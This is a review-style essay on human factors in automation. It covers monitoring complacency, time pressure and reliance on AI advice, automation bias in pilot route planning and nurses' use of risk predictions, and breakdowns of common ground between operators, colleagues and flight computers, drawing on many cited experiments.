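| Three tasks, constant low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | Detection stayed low, with no significant difference from high reliability |
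| Three tasks, variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | Above 80% after the fourth block |
| Manual monitoring | None | Above 70%, according to Gouraud and colleagues |
| Monitoring as the only task | Constant or variable | Very efficient, whatever the reliability |

The two multi-task groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. The number of faults cannot explain the gap, because on average both groups had the same number of missed faults to find: half of the constant group had the better automation and half the worse. The instruction to concentrate on the manual tasks cannot explain it either, since both groups received it, but it may have helped to keep detection low in the constant group.

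Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the gap using psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a mindset that forms when a person first encounters a device in a particular context and strengthens when later encounters are similar. Langer listed routine, repetition and extremes of workload among the conditions that produce it. Parasuraman and colleagues expected consistent automation performance to encourage this mindset and variable performance to keep people more open.

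For the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the experimenters switched the automation off completely to simulate a catastrophic failure, leaving every fault to the participants. Detection in the constant group improved but did not reach the level of the variable group. Participants may have been slow to abandon an old view of the automation, or they may simply have fallen into a habit of rarely looking at the gauges. The experimenters recorded key presses and did not ask participants what they believed, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

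The finding that high and low reliability made no difference also calls for some caution, because the 24 participants were split into small subgroups, and each person with the better automation had only two faults per block to find that the automation had missed. Gouraud and colleagues cite a different kind of experiment, by Manly and colleagues, in which people detected far fewer signals when signals were rare.

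### An attentional account and its critics

People monitored automation very well when they had nothing else to do, but less well when they had other tasks. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built on this pattern, arguing that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. They explained automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's output without enough checking, in similar terms. Their account fits other evidence that Gouraud and colleagues review, such as studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often when automation handled the task than when they did it by hand.

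The attentional account of complacency improves on the everyday meaning of the word because it does not depend on the operator's character. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word itself in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argue that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for failing to detect signals. Their objection applies more to the label than to the attentional account, but it raises the harder question of how much monitoring would have been enough.

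A simplified version of the gauge task makes the problem clearer. Suppose that a person glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises every fault in view. A fault lasts ten seconds, so a person who looks every $T$ seconds, with $T$ at least 10, catches it with probability

$$P = \frac{10}{T}.$$

An operator who checks the gauges every 12.5 seconds catches 80% of the faults and makes 48 glances per ten-minute block, while one who checks every 30 seconds catches about 33% with 20 glances. If the automation leaves only two faults per block, the 28 extra glances catch, on average, about one more fault. They are worth making only if catching that fault matters more than how much the glances disrupt the joystick task. The operator who checks every 30 seconds may therefore be neglecting the gauges or dividing attention sensibly, and we can't tell which from the detection rate alone.

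*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses this problem by scoring the efficiency of different ways of dividing attention in a similar flight simulation. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others, which supports the original finding that something was wrong with their monitoring. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made their monitoring worse.

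Incident reports cannot resolve the dispute. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study of NASA's database in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. This overlap is not surprising, because over-reliance was already suspected in these cases. The figure also does not show how often equally inattentive crews had no incident to report.

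### Time pressure and AI advice

Swaroop and colleagues ran two experiments on whether people rely more on AI advice when they are in a hurry. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules, and some symptoms led to others. Two medicines were acceptable. The one that accounted for more of the symptoms earned full credit, and the other earned half. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%.

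Some participants saw the AI's advice before they answered. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A mixed group got advice in one of these two ways, or no advice, at random. The experimenters measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people gave as their own answer.

In the first experiment, where everyone worked both with and without timers, overreliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Habits from the timed shifts seemed to carry over, so the second experiment assigned 316 new people to a single 20-minute session either with or without timers.

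| Advice in the second experiment | Average score, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Overreliance, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 and 0.51 | 86 and 44 | Not applicable |
| Before answering | 0.77 and 0.74 | 76 and 41 | 41% and 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 and 0.76 | 79 and 55 | 36% and 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 and 0.73 | 76 and 54 | 50% and 44% |

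Time pressure significantly increased overreliance when people saw the AI's advice first. Their average score barely fell, though, while the average for people without advice dropped sharply. Relying on the AI was a reasonable way to save time in this task, since the AI alone would have scored 0.70, but it lowered people's scores on the puzzles where the AI was wrong or second-best.

The measure of overreliance can include people who made the same mistake as the AI without following its advice. A hurried person might well choose the second-best medicine on their own. Scores without advice also fell under pressure, so some of the rise in "overreliance" may be a rise in independent errors.

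The second-best medicines are more relevant to frames than the gauges are. A participant could check such a recommendation against the rules, find it acceptable and stop, without looking for a medicine that explained more symptoms. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the first hypothesis would have passed the threshold. Time pressure may have lowered the threshold or left no time to search again. The published overreliance figures combine second-best and wrong recommendations, so they do not show how often people stopped for this reason.

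Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Shortening the time for this first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, and shortening the time to reconsider afterwards usually reduced it.

These results fit together if time pressure favours whichever answer the person considers first. A hurried person is more likely to keep the AI's recommendation if it comes first, and has less time to reconsider their own choice if they have already made one. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, overreliance rose slightly among people who answered first, which does not fit this explanation neatly. However, the timers put pressure on both steps, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

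Asking operators to decide before they see the machine's advice can protect them from its mistakes, but under time pressure it could also lead an operator with a wrong frame to stick with it even when the machine is right.

People also differed in how much they relied on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into an "overrelier" half and a "not-overrelier" half, and behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half someone would be in during the last ten, with or without timers. The less reliant half scored better than both the AI alone and people without advice, but the more reliant half did not beat both. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant participants in the mixed group scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first, though this comparison is from an exploratory analysis of a small part of the sample.

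The second experiment cannot show whether time pressure makes only some people rely more on AI, because each participant worked under just one condition and we don't know how the same person would have behaved under the other. None of the personality traits measured significantly predicted who would overrely. The participants were also laypeople solving unfamiliar puzzles with all the information on the screen. A doctor in an emergency department has knowledge that is not on the screen, and may have more reason to resist the AI's advice or a stronger first answer to defend.

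### When there is too little to do

Low workload can also weaken monitoring. In a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, reviewed by Gouraud and colleagues, pilots flew the approach to an airport while the experimenters asked at set times what they were thinking about. With more automation and no need to act on the system, the pilots were more prone to mind wandering, meaning thoughts unrelated to the task. They tended to spend the time freed by automation on these thoughts rather than on planning the rest of the flight.

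An idle operator whose mind wanders may not notice that the situation has changed, whereas a busy one may never get round to questioning an old frame. Gouraud and colleagues describe a model by Smallwood and colleagues in which a lapse of attention reduces what a person takes in, leading to a poorer understanding of the situation. The person then finds less in the environment to hold their attention, so more lapses follow. Gouraud and colleagues also suggest that complacency may free attention for unrelated thoughts, but they leave open whether complacency leads to mind wandering or the other way round.

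It is less certain how much harm these lapses do. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that people cannot sustain perfect attention. But in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, researchers estimated that over time people had more frequent mental lapses, became less inclined to guess that a signal was present, and had less noise in their mental processing. These changes partly cancelled out, and their effect on observed responses was modest.

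These influences combine in the return to manual control, when automation fails to do something and the operator has to do it instead. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation lowered workload and improved routine performance, but that people coped worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues tested 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 2025). For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself, and for the other half it highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict and left the decision to the student. In both conditions the automation missed six of the 30 conflicts and handled the rest correctly. Every three minutes the students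 rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement on a ten-point scale.

Students with the more extensive automation resolved about as many of the conflicts it missed, but took about 12 seconds longer to do so. The two groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly, so low workload does not obviously explain the delay. Across both groups, students resolved fewer of these conflicts when they had recently felt busier than usual. For each point of workload above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed. Unusual fatigue had a similar but smaller effect.

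The team hoped to confirm the results of its 2022 study, which used the more extensive automation, but several did not hold up. In 2022, students whose trust had risen above their own average were slower to step in, and those with generally low fatigue became faster when they were more tired than usual. Neither pattern appeared in the comparable group in 2025. The 2022 study also found no effect of workload, whereas in the new study higher workload lowered accuracy. The 2025 students reported more fatigue and workload overall, which may account for some of the differences.

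The trust result is the hardest to reconcile with a simple theory of complacency, in which trust makes people less watchful. Across both groups in the 2025 study, students were more likely to catch the automation's failures when they trusted it more than usual. When the team analysed the groups separately, the effect appeared only with the less extensive automation. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as students learned what the automation would highlight. If so, higher trust went with a more accurate frame and did not make students less watchful.

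The experimenters measured workload but did not set it, so periods that felt busy may have differed in other ways from periods that felt calm. But the students rated their workload before the failures, so missing a conflict could not have raised their ratings.

### From a missed signal to a frame

An operator who misses a fault may not have looked at the display, may have looked without registering the reading, or may have noticed the reading and explained it away. Only the last is direct evidence that the operator kept a frame despite contrary data. The gauge experiments and the air traffic control study count all three as misses.

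The evidence is strongest for effects on attention and accuracy. People catch fewer of the faults that automation misses when they have other tasks to do, at least when the automation's reliability is constant. Time pressure can make people accept more bad advice when they see the advice first, though only one of Swaroop and colleagues' two experiments found a significant increase. Neither result shows what people believed about the system.

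Some studies come closer to measuring the operator's understanding. In an experiment by Willems and Truitt, cited by Gouraud and colleagues, air traffic controllers who passively monitored traffic were slower to answer questions about it, and they recalled less of it as the traffic load increased. In another experiment, by Carmody and Gluckman, higher levels of automation led to heavy losses of understanding in complex tasks. These results concern the contents of a frame, but a controller who recalls fewer aircraft has a less complete picture, not necessarily a mistaken one.

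To show that workload holds a wrong frame in place, an experimenter would have to give people a false belief about the automation, show them a diagnostic cue, and vary how busy they were. The experimenter would then have to ask them what they thought the automation was doing, because a person can correct a drop in airspeed without finding out what caused it.

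## How an aid's output shapes what the operator looks for

A busy operator may keep a wrong frame because they lack time to question it. They can also pick up a wrong frame from an AI aid, sometimes before forming one of their own. A recommendation, highlight or summary that comes first can act as an anchor, affecting what the operator looks for as well as what they conclude, even though designers usually intend it as one more fact to weigh.

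*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by researchers who test such aids, gives an invented example in which a nurse on a night shift uses a dashboard that rates patients by their vital signs. It labels one patient "low risk", so she moves on to others. Minutes later the patient's oxygen level plunges. The software had missed a slow rise in the patient's heart rate over several hours.

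Suppose this nurse had opened the chart. She would already have seen the label, so she would probably have read the chart as that of a stable patient. If the display highlighted some of the readings, she would have looked at those first and might not have looked at the heart rate, even though it was on the chart. The label would also have led her to ask whether "low risk" looked right, which a few normal readings can seem to confirm, instead of asking what was happening to the patient. In Zheng and colleagues' procedure, the label affects which hypotheses she retrieves, and the highlights affect which evidence she extracts.

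### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's output without checking it enough. It can lead an operator to act on wrong advice or, as in the nurse's case, to do nothing because the aid gave no warning. Researchers usually count a case as automation bias when the aid was wrong and the operator followed it, regardless of what the operator believed.

A person can accept a wrong answer without adopting the frame behind it. A pilot might take a computer's route around a storm because he has no time to plan another, but still think the storm may move. He would then watch it and turn away early if it did. A second pilot who flies the same route but has come to treat the forecast as settled has less reason to watch. A person can also reject the answer and keep the frame. A third pilot might turn down the computer's route but judge every alternative by the forecast alone.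 An experimenter who recorded only the chosen routes could not tell the first two pilots apart, and would count the third as free of automation bias.

### Pilots and a route between two storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how suggestions affect a person's thinking by watching 30 commercial airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather while thinking aloud. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each spent about half of a three-hour session learning one of three versions of a planning program, then worked through four cases.

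All versions offered the same weather maps and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route. In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on navigation points. The search version also let them set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a detour as soon as the case loaded, based on default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The experimenter told these pilots they could accept the detour, keep the original route or develop their own.

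The program treated the weather forecast as certain, which its designers knew was a simplification. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, lists measures of forecast uncertainty among the things a description of the planning problem needs to include. The designers left these measures out of the program's description of the problem, and Layton and colleagues chose the third case because this omission would produce a poor suggestion.

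The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group took the program's detour. For the second and fourth cases, the count includes any detour in the same direction.

| Case | The program's detour | Sketching | Search | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | North, fairly close to the storm; reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North, with a tailwind; the better direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
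| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two severe storms; poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North; slightly faster, but the storm was moving that way | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Later writers tend to remember the third case. The suggested route passed between two large thunderstorms that could have grown together, and 40% of the pilots with the automatic version took it. Smith and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. That is correct, but the counts were four pilots and one pilot. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for these counts. A chi-square test, which they used elsewhere, gives a probability of about 0.30 that chance alone would produce differences at least this large.

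The first case provides much stronger evidence that the program influenced the pilots, though there the influence did no harm. Of the 20 pilots who could get a computed route, 18 took it, compared with two of the ten who sketched, a statistically significant difference. Six of the sketchers flew further north, and the recordings suggest why. To draw a northern detour, a pilot had to decide at one navigation point whether to turn towards the destination or stay north for another leg. When he zoomed in to find the next point to click on, he could see that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm. Some pilots then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved.

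Most pilots with a computed route never reached that decision. They looked at the route on the national map, often compared its fuel and time with the original route's, and accepted it. The original route ran into a solid line of thunderstorms, so almost any detour would have looked good by comparison. None of these 20 pilots worked out detours on both sides of the storm, whereas four of the ten sketchers did. Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that a suggestion might make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they did not notice that this applied here, and they admit making the same oversight as the pilots who accepted the route.

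In the second case the computed routes helped. Four of the people who sketched their own routes chose a southern one, where headwinds increased fuel use by about 3% and flight time by eight minutes. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map.

In the third case, some pilots took the poor eastern route even after working out alternatives. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out detours in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those with the search version. Several of the nine produced a better western route but rejected it because moderate turbulence was predicted in its last third, then went back to the eastern route because they had no other. They showed no sign of considering that the storms on either side of the eastern route might not follow the forecast.

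These pilots had evaluated the alternative, but they rejected the western route for a single fault, turbulence, and did not apply a comparable test to the route already on the screen. Turbulence was also one of the program's two default limits, so they may have adopted the program's criterion as well as its route. The evidence for this is weak, because turbulence matters to pilots anyway, and pilots using each of the three versions sometimes rejected a route on a single criterion. One sketcher arrived at the poor eastern route by himself, choosing the next leg at each point without comparing the two directions. For these reasons, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

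The team also ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, and described it in a follow-up report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) discussed dispatchers and pilots together. They concluded that a suggestion which appears while a person is still working out the problem can influence how the person assesses the situation and evaluates other solutions. A poor suggestion can strongly push the person towards a poor decision. The 30 pilots in this paper appear to be those from 1994, so the new evidence comes from the dispatchers.

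Smith, McCoy and Layton use "brittleness" to mean a program's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate or deliberately simplified. In *Weasel*, a paper on a military planning aid, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder write that the problem in the flight study was that the routes were optimal for fuel but riskier than people would accept. They add that the harm seemed smaller when people had explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution.

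A technician who works with a diagnostic expert system, a program that reasons from rules written by specialists, may have less freedom than the pilots, who could open any map they liked. Such a program can request one measurement after another, leaving the technician to supply the results. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system whose diagnosis had gone wrong. The data/frame theory suggests that recovery would be difficult because each measurement depends on the program's current diagnosis, so a technician who only follows instructions may never take the one that would contradict it. To recover, the technician would need an independent idea of how the equipment works and would have to be willing to take a measurement the program had not requested.

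### Nurses and predictions of emergencies

Morey, Rayo and colleagues tested a more recent kind of aid, which predicts whether a hospital patient will need emergency attention. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and summarised them for AI Frontiers. They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each review ten historical intensive care cases and rate their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. A good judge should rate the patients who turned out to be emergencies higher than the others.

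The researchers compared four displays. One had no AI assistance, another gave the predicted chance of an emergency as a percentage, a third marked the vital signs that the software had identified as relevant, and the fourth showed both the percentage and the markings.

When the predictions were most correct, participants performed 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other patients without AI. Suppose that unaided nurses give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, and that performance is the three-point gap between them. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8, a 100% loss closes it, and a 120% loss reverses it to −0.6, so that the nurses worry slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.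 AI Frontiers reports reversals of this kind, in which participants rated emergencies as non-emergencies and the other way round.

Adding the markings to the percentage made no significant difference. The markings alone had a similar but weaker effect. They contain no verdict and only direct attention to part of the evidence, but that was apparently enough to move people's judgments in both directions. Participants could still have guessed the software's prediction from the markings, so the result does not prove that selecting the evidence changed their minds.

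Misleading predictions also led participants to make mistakes on cases that they handled easily on their own but the software performed poorly on. The participants' strengths therefore did not make up for the software's weaknesses. AI Frontiers presents this as a finding about human experts, but licensed nurses made up less than 3% of the sample, so the results mainly concern students. The figures also describe only the best and worst predictions, and do not show what would happen on an average night in a ward.

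### When the operator's own frame has just failed

An aid's output sometimes contradicts the frame an operator already has. *Sensemaking and AI* (Di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026) reports three experiments on how people respond to an unexpected suggestion from an AI system that does not reveal its reasons. Following earlier research, the paper distinguishes engaged from unengaged responses. In an engaged response, a person tries to understand the suggestion before deciding what to do with it. In an unengaged response, the person accepts or rejects it without examining it.

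People normally ignore or explain away suggestions that conflict with their frame. But di Prisco and Dello Russo argue that this changes when the frame fails unexpectedly, because the person then needs an explanation for the failure and the AI's suggestion is available. They expected people to anchor on that suggestion, partly because people commonly think of AI as highly rational and partly because the failure has made them doubt their own judgment.

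In Di Prisco and Dello Russo's first experiment, people whose frame had failed were more likely to accept the AI's suggestion blindly, but also more likely to put effort into explaining it. Because these reactions seemed opposed, the researchers ran a second experiment in which participants thought aloud. Some participants stopped working on the original task and concentrated on finding reasons why the AI might be right, while ignoring other cues in front of them. The researchers call this "problematization pivoting". Their third experiment provided evidence that these reactions can harm performance when the suggestion is wrong.

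For example, if a repair that should have worked did not, and the diagnostic software named the fuel pump, a mechanic might spend the next hour working out how a pump could cause these symptoms. He would be thinking hard, and by the researchers' definition he would even be engaged, since he is trying to understand the suggestion. But he would be asking "why would it be the pump?" instead of "what is wrong with this engine?", and might never test the ignition.

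A surprise can prompt operators to question their understanding of the situation, but it also makes them less confident in it. If the aid is showing an unexplained suggestion at that moment, they may adopt the interpretation it implies without rechecking the evidence.

### Deference and saved effort

People could produce many of these results without any change of frame. One possibility is that they defer to the aid because it is usually right. This can be entirely rational, even though it leads to errors whenever the aid is wrong. Suppose that a nurse thinks a patient has a 20% chance of becoming an emergency, and that the aid flags 90% of emergencies and 10% of other patients. If the aid flags this patient, Bayes' rule gives

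$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{emergency})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{no emergency})} = \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = \frac{9}{4},$$

or a chance of about 69%. (This assumes that the aid's mistakes are unrelated to whatever the nurse has already taken into account.) If the flag is false, she will worry about the wrong patient, although she has reasoned correctly.

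Deference could explain losses as large as those in the nursing experiment. If every prediction is either very good or very misleading, with gains of 60% and losses of 108% (the midpoints of the two ranges), relying on the aid improves performance on average as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions mislead. Whether the participants were deferring sensibly therefore depends on how often the predictions misled them, what they had reason to believe about the aid's accuracy, and how much harm each kind of error does, since a missed emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary visit to the bedside.

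Rational deference does not explain the easy cases as well. A nurse who puts the chance of an emergency at 2% should raise it only to about 16% after the same flag. If participants were confident about the cases they handled well alone, rational deference should not have reversed their judgments. It could have if they were usually right about these cases without being sure. Their ratings of concern do not show which was true, because they do not measure certainty.

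The flight-planning experiment does not rule out deference either. Every pilot did the cases in the same order, so those with the automatic version saw two good suggestions before the poor one, which gave them some reason to trust it. Varying the order would have shown whether that mattered. But a pilot who simply trusted the program would have had little need to work out a western route and find a reason to reject it.

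The other possibility is that people accept the aid's answer to save effort, while their own view of the situation stays the same. This fits the first flight-planning case, where pilots with computed routes explored less. It fits the third case less well, because pilots with the automatic version explored in more directions than anyone else. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers counted directions. A pilot who already had an eastern route on the screen needed only one route in another direction to be counted as considering two, while a pilot who sketched routes had to draw both.

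Morey, Rayo and colleagues reject the effort explanation for their nurses. Their further analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were right or wrong, and they conclude that the aid changed how people thought about the patients. This is plausible, but people who barely checked the predictions would also fail to recognise the wrong ones. A record of which vital signs participants examined, and for how long, would be better evidence. Di Prisco and Dello Russo's think-aloud experiment comes closer, because it recorded people working hard on the AI's suggestion while neglecting the task. Saving effort could explain why other participants accepted the suggestion blindly, but it cannot explain why these people worked hard on it. Deference does not explain that work well either, because someone who trusts the AI has no need to search for reasons why it might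 be right.

Saved effort and a changed frame may be hard to separate in practice because one can lead to the other. In the first case, the pilots who drew their own routes zoomed in because they needed something to click on, not because they meant to think about uncertainty. On the zoomed-in map, they then saw a reason to doubt the forecast. The other pilots avoided this work, so they didn't see the view that would have led them to question the forecast.

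When the experimenters asked about the third case afterwards, two pilots who had chosen the eastern route said the western one was better. One had used the automatic version, and the other was the sketcher who had found the eastern route himself. Whatever had narrowed their view did not last beyond the task, and a suggestion could not have narrowed the sketcher's view because he never received one.

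## Why a mismatch goes unnoticed and grows

People who work together often start with different frames too, but they usually sort out the differences in a few words. Psychologists who study conversation have described how they do this, and their account helps explain why a difference can persist between an operator and a machine, or sometimes between two people in the same cockpit.

### How people establish common ground

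*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a chapter for the book *Organizational Simulation*, begins with an exchange between two anaesthesiologists during brain surgery. While the senior one was away checking on another case, the patient's heart slowed down. The junior doctor treated it, and the heart rate overshot. The senior doctor came back, glanced at the monitors and remarked that the heart was beating fast. His colleague replied that this was better than slow. The senior doctor could tell from this reply, which would have meant almost nothing to a stranger, that the heart had been slow earlier, and the two could start looking for why it had slowed.

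The doctors were relying on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that parties to a joint task share and rely on each other to share. Two pilots who have separately read the same weather report both know about the storm, but that knowledge isn't common ground until something shows each pilot that the other has read the report too.

In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark makes this precise. A proposition $p$ is common ground for a group if there is some basis $b$ such that:

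1. everyone in the group has information that $b$ holds;
2. $b$ indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
3. $b$ indicates to everyone that $p$.

In Clark's example, he and his son are looking at a conch shell on a beach. The basis for their common ground is the scene in front of them, where each can see the shell and can see that the other sees it too. The basis has to be the same for both. Clark also imagines that he and his son both believe he will be home at six, Clark because of a note his son never read, and his son because of a note Clark never received. They agree, but neither has good reason to think they have an understanding.

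People can't check their common ground directly, so each person acts on a belief about what they share, and these beliefs can differ. Clark might think that he and his son both take the shell for a snail shell, while his son thinks that they both take it for a conch. They could admire it together for an hour without noticing the difference. The error would emerge only if Clark later mentioned the snail shell and his son asked what snail shell he meant.

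*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people add to their common ground through a process called grounding. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. In a recorded conversation from the paper, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats the last few words as a question, he confirms them, and she answers no. Until that exchange, he had spoken the question but had not succeeded in asking it. The two can move on once both believe that she has understood him well enough for their current purposes. People also try to keep their joint effort low, so they often say something rough and rely on the other person to ask about it, which saves time only if the other person asks.

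Clark's ladder of joint actions has four steps. The recipient of a message must attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Klein and colleagues illustrate the steps with an e-mail. A virus may keep it from arriving, or the recipient may be in a rush and open it only to see what it is about, or he may read all of it and misunderstand. If he replies with a time for the meeting it proposes, the sender can infer that he has read it, because a later step is evidence of the earlier ones. Inferring a later step from an earlier one is risky, since a message that arrives may go unread or be misunderstood.

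Even an action is good evidence of understanding only if a misunderstanding would probably have led the recipient to act differently.

### The Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown

In the incidents that Klein and colleagues studied, teams were continually losing common ground and repairing it. One kind of loss came up so often that they gave it a name, the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. It works like this:

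1. A thinks that B knows something.
2. B does not know it and has no idea that he should.
3. B therefore doesn't ask about it.
4. A takes the absence of a question as a sign that B knows.

A flight from Dallas to Miami fits this pattern. The airline's dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and air traffic control. He then turned to the 30 or so other flights he was handling. The next control centre rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the old one. The captain agreed because he assumed the centre knew about the storms, but the controller there had incomplete weather data for the region and was concentrating on other routes. The old route trapped the aircraft south of the storms, where it circled until it ran low on fuel and the crew decided to fly through the weather to land. The dispatcher could have explained why he had changed the route,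 but he did not know the centre had rejected it.

In another of their examples, researchers gave an airline crew in a flight simulator a fuel leak in one wing. Such a leak is unlikely, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain correctly reasoned that a leak would make that wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. That seemed to point to the gauge, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

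When the crew watched the video afterwards, the captain and the flight engineer thought this answer had misled them. The first officer asked to see the tape again and objected to the question. The aircraft had been handling badly, and he had been so busy keeping it level that he lost track of the discussion. He had assumed the other two knew about the leak, and because he could keep the aircraft level, he truthfully reported no trouble.

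The captain and the first officer had both made the mistake that A makes in the breakdown. The captain assumed that the first officer knew what the question was for, and the first officer assumed that the captain already knew about the leak, so neither saw a reason to say more. The first officer gave his explanation after watching himself mislead the crew, which gave him a motive to blame the question. But his explanation does show why a pilot struggling with an unbalanced aircraft would say that he had no trouble.

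The breakdown tends to grow because A interprets whatever B does next by assuming that B knows. If B does something odd, A has to explain it, and the explanation affects how A understands the next event. The simulator crew began with one doubtful belief, that the gauge was wrong. After the captain's question, they also believed that the aircraft was handling normally, and the two beliefs supported each other. To discover the leak, they now had to doubt a colleague's word as well as their own suspicion of the gauge. Meanwhile the tank was emptying, so the mistake would have become more dangerous even if nobody had added to it.

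Klein and colleagues apply the same idea to machines, using a simulator experiment by Nadine Sarter and David Woods. A pilot enters the altitude limits for points on the way to runway 24 Left. Air traffic control then changes the runway to 24 Right, and the pilot enters the change. The flight computer accepts it and deletes all the altitude limits. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the displays. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. The other 14 eventually noticed, but 12 of them did so too late to keep the aircraft within the limits.

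A human colleague would have kept to the altitude limits, because both people would have known that they still applied. The computer's acceptance of the new runway also looked like confirmation to the pilots, but it was good evidence only that the computer had received the entry, not that it had kept the limits. A colleague's silence is at least weak evidence that he has understood, because he might have asked if he hadn't, but the silence of a flight computer that has no means of asking isn't evidence of anything.

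### Weak cues and diagnostic cues

These cases and the experiments on workload suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Most observations fit both the operator's frame and the machine frame.
2. Operators read silence as agreement.
3. Workload reduces checking.
4. Operators explain anomalies away.

If all four premises are true, an operator comes across little that would reveal a mismatch, gets no warning of it from the machine, rarely looks for it and dismisses the signs that do appear. But there is a serious objection to each of them.

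The first premise is about how much an observation can reveal. An observation's likelihood ratio is its probability if the frames differ, divided by its probability if they match. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a mismatch after the observation equal the prior odds times this ratio. A diagnostic cue has a high ratio, so it raises the odds a lot.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an operator starts with a 5% chance that the frames differ, which is odds of 1 to 19. Five independent observations with a ratio of 1.1 each give

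$$\frac{1}{19} \times 1.1^5 \approx 0.085,$$

or a probability of about 8%. One observation with a ratio of 20 gives odds of 20 to 19, or about 51%. After five slightly odd observations, the operator has little more reason to worry than before, but one diagnostic cue makes a mismatch about as likely as not. On Turkish Airlines 1951, the idle thrust levers had a ratio close to 1 for about 70 seconds, because a working autothrottle would have kept them there too.

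If every observation brought new information, an operator who watched a system for hours should eventually notice most mismatches, because about 31 observations with a ratio of 1.1 weigh as much as one with a ratio of 20. But 31 glances at the same ambiguous label are worth little more than one, and the operator would also have to keep count of oddities that didn't seem worth remembering at the time. The first premise therefore explains why a mismatch is hard to notice early, but not why someone with plenty of time and varied evidence would miss it, especially as operators can look for a diagnostic cue, as the captain did when he asked about the handling.

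### Silence and easy replies

Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation want positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, a fitting reply or continued attention. If a listener turns away or looks puzzled, the speaker usually does something about it. Clark and Brennan therefore reject the second premise, at least for conversation, along with the assumption in many accounts of language that speakers take themselves to have been understood unless they hear otherwise.

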